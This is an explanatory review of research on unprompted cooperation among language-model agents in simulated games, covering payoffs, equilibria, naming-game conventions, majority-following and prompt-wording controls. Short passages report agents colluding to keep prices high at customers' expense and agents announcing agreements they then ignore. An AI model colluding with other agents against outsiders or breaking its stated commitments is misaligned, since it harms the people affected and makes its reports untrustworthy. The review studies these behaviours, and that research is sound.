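# Unprompted cooperation among language-model agents in simulations

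## Language-model agents and the games used to test cooperation

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes a language-model agent when a second program repeatedly gives it the state of a simulated situation and prompts it for its next words or action. Since about 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated games, markets and emergencies without instructing them to cooperate, and recorded whether they do. Cooperation without such an instruction is called unprompted, or spontaneous, cooperation.

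Most of the games are much older than the models. Economists and psychologists had people play them for decades, and researchers can use the theory developed around them to calculate what a purely selfish player would do. Every test needs that baseline, because without it a cooperation rate (the share of choices that are cooperative) of, say, 60% is hard to interpret.

### How a simulation runs

In these simulations, the models choose the actions and a program runs the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) describes one such program, FAIRGAME. The researcher first writes a file that sets the scoring, the permitted actions, the number of rounds or the stopping rule, and which models play. In each round, the program sends each agent's model a prompt containing the rules and the record of earlier rounds, then searches the reply for an action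 such as "Contribute" or "Keep". It calculates each agent's score from the combined choices, adds the choices and scores to the record, and starts the next round. In some designs, the agents also write messages, which the program copies into the other agents' prompts before any of them chooses an action.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of long repeated games, includes in its appendix a complete prompt, the text given to the model. The prompt gives the agent a player number, the current round number, the rules, and a list of past rounds with each player's action and points. It also says that there is a 99% chance of another round and tells the agent to maximise its own long-run total. The agent must reason in at most 500 words, then write its action, A0 or A1, on a new line in a fixed format. The format matters because the program can only score replies it can read.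 In an early prisoner's dilemma experiment reviewed in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024), about 28% of replies contained no clear choice. A researcher who drops such replies may get a different cooperation rate from one who asks again.

A few settings recur in almost every study. A persona is a description of a character that the researcher adds to the prompt, for instance that the agent is selfish or has a certain name and gender. Memory usually means the number of past rounds that the program copies into the prompt, since the model keeps nothing between requests. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0 to 80 rounds. Temperature is a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Near zero, the same prompt almost always produces the same reply. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.7, while Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026)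 set it to 1 in *CoopEval*, a comparison of arrangements that might sustain cooperation. A single run at such values is weak evidence, so researchers repeat each condition. Huynh and colleagues did so ten times in their group games.

In self-play, every agent is a copy of the same model. In machine learning, the term also refers to training a program by having it play against itself, but in most of these tests the model stays fixed and only the prompt changes. Self-play takes few resources and is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how a model treats a different one, so Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up of six models.

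Researchers also tend to hide the game's name and give the actions neutral labels, such as "A0" and "A1" or "Option A" and "Option B", because a model trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma might repeat the textbook answer. Neutral labels are easy to mix up, so anyone checking a study should work through the scoring by hand. Huynh and colleagues describe Option A as defection in their prisoner's dilemma, but in their baseline scoring table, Option B is the choice that exploits the other player.

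### Payoffs, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is the number of points a player receives for a given combination of everyone's choices. Game theory assumes that this number captures everything the player cares about. Experimenters approximate this with human participants by paying them. A language model instead receives only a line of text reporting its points, which is one reason Tewolde and colleagues instruct each agent to maximise its own total. If anything, the instruction encourages selfishness, so any cooperation that follows has to come from the structure of the game or from habits the model acquired in training.

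A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If *s* is the whole set of choices, *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s choice, *s*₋ᵢ is everybody else's, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, then *s* is an equilibrium if *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ′ available to that player. The outcome need not be good for anyone. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates.

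The best known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Each robber cares far more about their own freedom than about the other's fate.

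Tewolde and colleagues turn this into points. Silence becomes "cooperate" and confession becomes "defect", the choice that serves the chooser at the group's expense.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2 points each | first 0, second 3 |
| **First player defects** | first 3, second 0 | 1 point each |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second player. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 point, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's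 by 2.

Payoffs vary between studies, and even a small change can affect how a cooperation rate should be interpreted. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a standard version of the game, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 against 0 when one player exploits the other, and a harsh version in which the exploiter gets 7. In a single round, both versions have the same equilibrium. Over many rounds of the harsh version, however, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. A cooperation rate of 50% in that version could therefore reflect either a failure to cooperate or successful turn-taking, and readers need the round-by-round record to tell which.

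### A public goods game with three players

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Tewolde and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use a version in which each of three players holds 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, including those who put in nothing. Each contributed point therefore returns 0.5 to every player, which leaves the contributor 0.5 worse off than if they had kept it.

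| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping the point is always better by 0.5, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which leaves each player with 1. Had all three contributed, each would have 1.5. (Within a single round, a player who keeps the point finishes a full point ahead of one who contributes. The cost of the decision is still only 0.5, because a player who switches to contributing also enlarges the pool.)

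*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) states that the multiplier must be greater than 1 but less than the number of players for the game to pose a dilemma. Below 1, contributing would waste points, and above the number of players, contributors would get back more than they gave. Between those limits, the temptation not to contribute can be large or tiny. Huynh and colleagues had three agents decide whether to contribute 10 points, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. An agent that contributes loses about 6.3 points net at 1.1, but only about a third of a point at 2.9.

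### Coordination games

Some games that look like tests of cooperation involve no sacrifice. In a coordination game, players gain by matching one another's choices, and nobody gains by breaking the match. The usual example is the stag hunt. Suppose two hunters who go after a stag together get 5 points each, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

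Doubt about each other keeps the hunters from the better outcome. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt the stag will hunt it too, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma the same agent will defect whatever it expects. High cooperation in a stag hunt is therefore evidence that agents can settle on a good joint plan, but little evidence of whether they would make sacrifices for one another. The same caution applies to simulated emergencies and team tasks, where it is often unclear at first which kind of game the researcher has built.

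### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

All of these sums are for a single round. If the same players meet again, a choice now can affect what the others do later, so a selfish player can do better by cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, whether cooperating or defecting earns more depends on *p*, the chance after each round that another follows. Suppose the other player uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *p*) points. A player who defects at once gets 3 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The two totals are equal when *p* is one half, and cooperating earns more when *p* is higher. At the 80% that Tewolde and colleagues use, the cooperator expects 10 points and the defector 7. At the 99% that Liu and colleagues use, the totals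 are 200 and 102. The three-player public goods game has the same threshold of one half, but a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the other contributor.

The argument depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so selfish players defect there. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that a known length leaves a single, inefficient equilibrium, as in the one-round game, and that inefficient equilibria also arise when players heavily discount future payoffs. The argument also depends on memory. With no past rounds in the prompt, an agent cannot tell whether anyone has defected, so it cannot carry out a threat to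 punish defection.

Even under the right conditions, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In a companion entry, Swistak describes the "folk theorems", which show that a great many equilibria exist once players care enough about the future, including one in which everybody defects in every round. Theory therefore does not predict a particular cooperation rate in an open-ended repeated game. Cooperation in such a game does not prove generosity either, because a selfish agent that can work out the payoffs may also cooperate.

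Chance would make some of these games very short and others very long, so Tewolde and colleagues tell the agents about the 80% chance but always run 15 rounds. They then weight each round's points by the probability that the game would have lasted that long.

### Why people run these tests

One reason to use language-model agents in experiments is to replace human participants. Lu and colleagues note that simulated players cost less and avoid some of the ethical difficulties of experiments on people, and that the experimenter can control more of the conditions and repeat them at will. They also warn that researchers need to benchmark models on a broad set of tasks before using them to study human behaviour. In their example, agents in a simulated social network chose connections partly by the other agents' names, which were random three-character strings. The network came closer to standard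 models of social networks only after the researchers reshuffled the names at each step.

The other reason is an interest in the agents themselves. Companies are beginning to use them in commerce and finance, where they will meet agents that work for somebody else. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying what agents do in a given setting, much as researchers study people or animals, because a model's internal workings do not determine how it will act among others. Ordinary evaluations rarely test this. Of the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues counted only two as concerning multi-agent systems. More cooperation is not always the aim, since agents may cooperate with one another at the expense of outsiders.

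Using agents as substitutes for people requires different evidence from testing them before deployment. A researcher who wants a substitute for people has to show that the agents match human data from the same game, and preferably that they change their behaviour as people do when the rules change, whether or not anyone would deploy the model. A company about to let its purchasing agent negotiate with other firms' agents needs to test the actual model, with the instructions, memory and incentives it will have at work, against the kinds of agents it will meet. That agent does not have to behave like a person. Agents that contribute to the pool in every round, whatever the others do, would be a poor model of people and would be easy to exploit once deployed.

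## Deciding what counts as unprompted cooperation

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit definition of unprompted cooperation for language-model agents. Nothing in the prompt directs the agents to cooperate, and they come to do so because they realise, during the interaction, that it benefits them. Wu, Peng and colleagues put GPT-4 agents into a number-guessing game, a price competition between two firms and a simulated evacuation.

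Later citations often keep only the first half. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, cite the result as cooperation that forms "without explicit instructions", which anyone who has the prompt can check. The second half is a claim about why the agents cooperated, and it needs much more evidence.

### The two exclusions

Wu and colleagues rule out two kinds of cooperation. The first comes from prior knowledge or from alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards helpful and considerate answers. A model that shares because training made it agreeable is not sharing because of anything it learned about the game. The second comes from the prompt, which may contain a phrase that steers behaviour, such as "you may cooperate", or a keyword that reveals what the researcher is simulating (their example is "price war").

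If researchers publish the full prompt, readers can check it for hints to cooperate. They may disagree about whether a phrase is a hint, but they can all examine the same text.

Prior knowledge and alignment training have no comparable text that researchers can read. Their effects are spread across the model's billions of parameters, and the model can make the same choice by working out the payoffs, repeating a textbook strategy or following an agreeable habit. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't show which of these happened, because it can produce a sensible reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

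Wu and colleagues rely mainly on timing. In the price competition, the firms took hundreds of rounds to settle on higher prices, and the researchers argue that agents drawing on background knowledge would have sought the best joint price from the start. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed habit, but weaker evidence against prior knowledge in general. A model trained on accounts of price-fixing may have learned that sellers need time to establish it, and a trained tendency to go along with a partner has no effect until the partner moves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that models have behaviours derived from human data and human feedback.

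### Agreement, obedience and collusion

An agent that cooperates in a social dilemma gives up some reward, at least in the current round. Agents can also agree, by making the same choice or stating the same view, without giving up anything, or they can obey a prompt that tells them to work together. A researcher can separate these cases by changing the design. Agents that were only obeying should stop working together when the instruction is removed, and agreement that depends on agents having no temptation to defect should break down once an agent can earn more by leaving the group.

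Collusion is cooperation among sellers at their customers' expense. Wu and colleagues describe tacit collusion as implicit coordination among firms that avoids a price war without any agreement, and cartel collusion as a formal agreement to fix prices. They count both as spontaneous cooperation. This fits the payoffs, because a seller that keeps its price high gives up sales it could win by undercutting the other. Collusion can therefore be good evidence of unprompted cooperation and still be something a regulator would want to stop.

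Agreement is the behaviour easiest to mistake for cooperation, because language models tend to shift towards opinions that appear in their input. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews the evidence. Weng and colleagues found conformity in all eleven models they tested, although the larger ones were more independent. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity increased with the number of unanimous peers and with how confident those peers sounded. Simulated agents that see one another's choices may therefore drift towards unanimity even when none of them gains from it.

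### Conventions among 24 agents

Experiments on conventions are a good test of the distinction. A convention is a shared but arbitrary practice, such as shaking hands instead of bowing. The usual experiment is the naming game, in which pairs of players try to produce the same word without discussing it first.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a coordination game in self-play with groups of 24 agents. The program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions, but it described a game between two players and did not mention a group. No points depended on what the group did.

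The study, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. With every model, the groups settled on a single letter. They did so within about 15 population rounds, except with Llama 2, the oldest model. A population round contains as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from 26 names.

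In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter that had just produced a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. A letter with a slight lead therefore produces more matches and gains more users. After one sequence of two mismatches, the agents picked M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time. As a result, groups favoured M even though the agents' first choices were close to even, which the researchers call collective bias.

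*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with other models and word pairs, found that interaction could even reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". A group's agreement on an option is thus poor evidence that its members favoured it to begin with.

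Like the stag hunt, the naming game tests coordination rather than sacrifice. If its partner is going to say F, an agent earns 100 points by saying F and loses 50 by saying J, so it does 150 points better by matching. Everyone using the same letter is a Nash equilibrium, whichever letter it is. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, and with enough of them the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. A selfish player would also switch once enough of its partners used the other letter.

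Studies from 2026 keep the same incentives but change which agents interact. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) rewards matches between pairs but gives agents no incentive for group-wide consensus. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents in networks where each has three neighbours, and describes the task as a pure coordination game.

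### Whether the models already knew the game

The naming game also led to the clearest dispute so far about prior knowledge. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave the rules of the experiment to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the global outcome. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer cannot tell whether agents are developing a convention or reproducing prior knowledge of such games. They argue that using unfamiliar symbols would do little to solve this problem, because the model can still recognise the game's structure.

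In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every response assumed a single opponent. The textbook advice for two players is to keep using the first letter that succeeds. If agents followed it rigidly, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The reply also points out that a model repeating a memorized outcome would not abandon an established convention when a committed minority appeared.

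These are good arguments that the group-level pattern is not a memorised script. They don't show where the individual agent got its rule of repeating what worked and otherwise switching, and the reply grants that a model could infer such a rule from prior knowledge. By Wu and colleagues' standard, then, prior knowledge has not been ruled out even in this unusually well-examined case. The choice of game also matters. The reply uses a game with interchangeable options because no source could tell a model which letter will win. It raises more concern about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, because in informal tests in early 2024 most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

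Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested a simpler alternative explanation. Copies of one model that see the same ten names in the same order might all pick the same favourite, with no influence on one another. Conventions formed in ten of the twelve models tested. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of the eight models in this control still converged in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth converged in only two runs of three. Even then, agreement came at least twice as fast as in a conventional simulation without language models, which Bin Tareaf attributes to a liking for certain names that all the copies share. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction.)

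### Consensus among 1,000 agents

Another experiment removed the payoffs and gave the agents no memory. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) divided a group of agents evenly between two meaningless options, labelled k and z. The program then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current option, and asked which option it wanted to support. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 and drew press coverage that August, but its ten models date from 2023 and 2024.

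The researchers describe each model's tendency to follow the majority with one number, β, which they call the majority force. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)].

Suppose 60 agents in 100 support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. At β = 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which maintains the existing split. At β = 3.5, it picks that option about 80% of the time, and the majority grows quickly. For *N* agents to reach full agreement in a reasonable time, β must be above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below this threshold. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that size at about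 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. Their measurement of how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

Calling this cooperation would be a stretch, because no agent gains by agreeing or loses by dissenting. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports the finding with that caution and quotes De Marzo as saying that it shows "a basic ingredient is in place". The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes agents that "are asked to reach a consensus", but the published prompt contains no such request. A test is therefore better judged by its prompt than by a summary.

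A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), shows that agents can agree on a side they would not otherwise choose. Agents that started evenly split on a question about gender consistently settled on the same side, but when enough of them started on the other side, the group settled there instead. Agents running a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such reversal with the same pair of opinions.

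### Ranking prompts by what they give away

Prompts differ in how much they reveal about the behaviour the researcher is looking for. These examples run from most to least revealing.

| What the prompt gives away | Phrase from a real prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation ordered | "You must cooperate with other players" | Wu and colleagues, number guessing |
| Cooperation suggested | "Feel free to discuss anything, and make cooperation with each other" | Wu and colleagues, number guessing |
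| Cooperation implied by the story | "a multi-round partnership game" | Flint Ashery and colleagues, naming game |
| Only the agent's own goal stated | "Make sure your objective is maximizing your own profit" | Wu and colleagues, price competition |
| No goal stated | "reply with the opinion you want to support" | De Marzo and colleagues, majority following |

A prompt's level should be set by the phrase that most strongly suggests cooperation. The naming-game prompt includes an instruction for each player to maximise its own points, but it also contains the word "partnership", which moves it up a level. De Marzo and colleagues state no goal, but their standard prompt describes the other agents as "all your friends", which could encourage an agent to side with them.

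Most tests of cooperation should state only the agent's own goal. If the prompt states no goal and no payoff, nobody can tell whether cooperating served the agent, and Wu and colleagues' definition cannot apply. Prompts that order or suggest cooperation are still useful as control conditions.

Such a prompt states the permitted actions, the payoff for every combination of choices, what each agent can see, and how the game ends, then gives the agent's own goal in one sentence. It leaves out the name of the game, any word for the relationship between the players, and any action label that implies approval or blame. It can say that a match earns 100 points, because a player needs to know the rules, but calling the other player a partner would be a hint.

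An auditor should read the full text the model receives in the middle of a run, including the history, the messages and the request for the next action, because hints often sit outside the main description. In Wu and colleagues' evacuation simulation, the scenario only tells agents to escape as quickly as possible. A separate prompt for messages suggests that they share "which exit seems to be the best option for a quick escape", and the researchers then count advice about exits as cooperation. In the price competition, the message prompt invites any topic "that could potentially maximize your profit", and price is an obvious candidate for two sellers.

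### Controls for the wording

Relabelling the actions shows whether agents respond to the payoffs or to the names. De Marzo and colleagues found that models strongly preferred "yes" to "no" whatever the others chose, and that randomly swapping the two labels during the run didn't remove the preference. They used k and z instead, and swapped those at random to cancel out any remaining preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated their experiment with random six-character strings as labels, and kept only sets from which an agent with no history chose almost evenly. The order of the labels also needs to be controlled. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf reversed only the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, and the cooperation rate of Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points.

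Researchers can test neutral wording by comparing it with deliberately loaded wording. Bin Tareaf included one version of the prompt that described the two actions as acting fairly and exploiting, and another that called them safer and riskier. If a loaded version barely changes the results, a stray suggestive word in the main prompt is less likely to have affected them.

**Paraphrases** reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their rules as bullet points and as a narrative, and groups still reached a biased consensus. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions, some with "people" in place of "friends", and saw little or no variation in the most advanced models. Across Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting the same information differently produced a significant change in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content did so in 56 of 111. But a paraphrase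 can leave a hint in place. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase of the evacuation rewrites the description of the room but not the suggestion about exits, which is in another prompt.

As controls, Wu and colleagues ran the number-guessing game with an order to cooperate and with the line "You don't like to cooperate with other players". Agents given neither instruction cooperated at a level between the two, which the researchers take as support for calling the cooperation spontaneous. This does show that the agents were not behaving as if under orders, but a moderate tendency to cooperate, learned in training, would produce the same result.

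Questions that test whether a model recognises the game, like those of Barrie and Törnberg, belong in a separate session so that they don't affect play. A model may name the game but still respond to the payoffs, or follow a familiar pattern without naming the game. Bin Tareaf therefore added a condition in which the prompt names the experiment. If this doesn't change how the model plays, either it had already recognised the game or recognition makes little difference.

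### Questions for judging a test

*Would an agent have gained by deviating?* The answer should come from the scoring in the prompt, because the title of the game can mislead. Wu and colleagues describe all three of their situations as competitive. In the price competition, a seller could gain in the short run by undercutting its rival. In the number-guessing game, the agents closest to two thirds of the average win, and the prompt promises every winner the full 100 credits however many there are. If all 24 choose the same number, they all win, and an agent that switches to another number can't win any more. The evacuation has no exact solution, so it's hard to say whether an agent would have escaped sooner by keeping quiet.

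To check whether the text suggested the behaviour the researchers counted, a reader can compare that behaviour with every phrase the agents received, including the requests for messages. If the behaviour appears in the prompt, the run may still show that agents can carry out the suggestion well, but it cannot show that they thought of it. If the wording is only faintly suggestive, a control that removes the doubtful word can test whether it mattered.

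Wu and colleagues' definition requires agents to learn that cooperation benefits them, so their behaviour should change after the first round, and the change should depend on what the others did. Change alone is not enough, since De Marzo and colleagues' agents changed simply by following the majority. But if behaviour doesn't change, the interaction explains very little of it. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, Qwen3-8B agents contributed everything they had in both the first round and the tenth. They had no experience of one another when they first chose, so they cannot have learned to cooperate from playing together.

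## Designing a test in which agents talk before they choose

A common way to look for unprompted cooperation is to let agents talk before they act and compare them with agents that can't talk. If the talking agents do better as a group, and nobody told them to work together, they may have decided among themselves to cooperate. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in all three of their simulations. Two of them, a number-guessing game and an evacuation, show how much the conclusion depends on the payoffs, the measure of cooperation and the request for messages. The results are now dated, since they were published in November 2024 and came mainly from a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

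### Four phases

Each simulation moves through four phases, and the program queries the model in three of them.

1. **Communication.** The agents speak one after another. The program shuffles the order each round, and later speakers can read what earlier ones said.
2. **Planning.** Each agent privately states a strategy, meaning a general direction such as wanting prices to rise.
3. **Action.** Each agent makes a concrete choice, such as a number or a move.
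4. **Update.** The program works out the results and the new state of the simulation without querying the model.

This gives the researcher separate records of what an agent told the others, what it planned and what it did. If an agent proposes 33 to the group, privately plans to undercut it and then picks 25, the researcher can see a broken promise that the choice alone would not reveal. The three aren't always fully separate. In the number-guessing game, the agent gives its plan and its number in the same reply. In each round of the evacuation, an agent has only a 20% chance to talk and revise its plan, and otherwise keeps moving according to its old one.

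Wu and colleagues look for cooperation by picking out phrases such as "I agree with the group's consensus" in the message logs, and by comparing the outcomes of runs with and without talk. The outcomes are better evidence, because agents can profess agreement and then ignore it. In the number-guessing game, they are told in the prompt that they don't have to follow the strategy they announce.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

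In the number-guessing game, 24 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared investing to newspaper beauty contests. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down towards 0.

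Wu and colleagues gave the agents zero, one, two or three rounds of group discussion before a single choice, and ran each version 15 times. They measured cooperation by the variance of the 24 numbers the agents chose, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is zero when every agent picks the same number, and they take a falling variance as a sign that the agents are settling on a shared choice.

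Without discussion, the GPT-4 agents most often picked 33, with smaller clusters around 0, 22, 50 and 66. With discussion, the variance in their choices fell. When the prompt ordered the agents to cooperate, the variance dropped to zero after one round of talk and stayed there in all 15 runs. A persona that disliked cooperating produced much larger variances throughout.

That control condition added an order to cooperate, but it also removed a sentence that encouraged independence. In the ordinary version, the request for a message tells agents that they "do not need to follow other's idea". The cooperative version replaces this with a request to cooperate through the discussion. Some of the drop to zero may therefore come from removing that sentence. A cleaner control would keep the sentence and add the order, or remove the sentence without adding anything.

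Other models behaved differently. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the variance fell sharply after one round of discussion but rose again by the third. Its agents discussed strategy in general terms and seldom named a number, so some who seemed to agree picked 33 and others 66. Claude 3 Sonnet ran at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-4 at 0.7, so the model was not the only difference. With GPT-3.5, discussion brought no clear improvement and sometimes increased the variance.

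Wu and colleagues left out Gemini Pro and Claude 2 because their answers in a preliminary test, 30 and 33, were close to GPT-3.5's 33, while GPT-4 had picked 18. That is a weak reason, because 33 was also the number GPT-4 agents chose most often in the game itself. The steady fall in variance was found in only one version of one model, and screening out models that seem likely to do badly makes such a result look more general than it is.

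### Why nobody was tempted to defect

The study's main text describes a single winner who receives $1, but under the prompt the agents read, every winner receives the full 100 credits.

Suppose all 24 agents pick 33. The average is 33 and the target is 22. All the agents are equally close to the target, so each wins 100 credits. If one agent switches to 32, the average falls to 32.96 and the target to 21.97. That agent is now closest and wins alone, but it still gets 100 credits, while the other 23 get nothing. Switching to any number from 10 to 32 has the same effect, and switching to any other number loses. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to leave 33. The same argument applies to every other number the group might agree on, so all 101 possible agreements are Nash equilibria.

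Only a player who wants the others to lose has a reason to break such an agreement. Experimenters saw this in people twenty years earlier. In *Communication, coordination and competition in the beauty contest game*, Alba Fernández, Brañas Garza and colleagues (2004) ran the game in 11 university classrooms. They gave students one to three weeks to answer, left them free to talk, and awarded half a grade point to every winner. They chose this payoff to encourage communication, and they note that it can reduce the game to one of matching. They also used the most common number instead of the average, so that one stray answer couldn't spoil an agreement. Most guesses landed on a single number, though not always on 0. When students knew the theoretical solution but didn't share it, the researchers inferred that they cared about beating their classmates.

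If the 24 agents had to split a prize of 100 credits, each would have a reason to break an agreement. Agreeing on 33 would earn each of them about 4 credits, but an agent that alone switched to 32 would win all 100. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used this rule in the classic experiment and seated the players so that they could not talk. Under this rule, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, unless players must pick whole numbers, in which case everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium. If all 24 agents have settled on 1, an agent that switches to 0 moves the target to about 0.64, which is closer to 1, so it loses.

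Splitting the prize still doesn't make the game a social dilemma. The group receives 100 credits in total whatever its members choose, so an agreement can only change who gets them. If each winner gets the full prize, every additional winner adds 100 credits, up to 2,400 for the group, but nobody is tempted to break the agreement. A bonus for a lone winner could add that temptation, but agents could avoid it by agreeing on 0, where nobody can win alone.

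The fall in variance is therefore evidence that GPT-4 agents could use a conversation to coordinate, as in a stag hunt, but not evidence that they would make sacrifices.

A researcher can make agreement cost something while keeping the game simple. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), 36 agents in a network have up to 50 rounds to agree on one of two colours. Each agent has a preferred colour and receives £0.20 if the whole network settles on it, £0.15 if the network settles on the other, and nothing if there is no consensus. An agent that gives way therefore receives £0.05 less than it would if the network settled on its preferred colour. But once all the others have settled on one colour, it earns more by joining them than by holding out, so the game tests willingness to compromise rather than resistance to temptation.

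### What variance leaves out

If twenty-four agents each reasoned their way to 0, their choices would have zero variance even if they never communicated. In practice, models can give nearly identical answers this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the guessing game with no communication on models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked 44.44 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), even models from two different companies, ChatGPT and Claude, both answered 50 to the same prompt.

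Copies of one model also reach agreement more easily before they talk, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told agents that they were playing a copy of themselves and let them choose once, without talking. In most types of two-player game, several models scored above the Nash baseline, especially when they had to pick the same action to succeed. Larger teams were much less reliable.

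Wu and colleagues' runs without discussion largely deal with this problem, since the GPT-4 agents spread out when they couldn't talk. Talking evidently had an effect, but it could have worked in two ways. The agents may have agreed on a number, or one may have explained the logic of the game so well that the rest independently reached the same answer. Comparing runs would help distinguish these. If one group settles on 20 and another on 45, each has probably made its own agreement, but if every group ends up at 0, shared reasoning is the simpler explanation. The researcher should therefore report which numbers the groups chose as well as how far apart they were.

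Variance is also a poor measure of how well the group did. These are the results for some possible sets of choices under the rules in Wu and colleagues' prompt.

| Choices of the 24 agents | Variance | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| All pick 33 | 0 | 24 |
| All pick 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 pick 32 and 12 pick 33 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 23 pick 33 and 1 picks 100 | 179 | 23 |
| 12 pick 33 and 12 pick 66 | 272 | 12 |

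If half the group picks a number that is one too high, the group loses half the possible reward even though its members nearly agree. A single agent whose number is wildly wrong raises the variance to 179, but the group loses only that agent's 100 credits.

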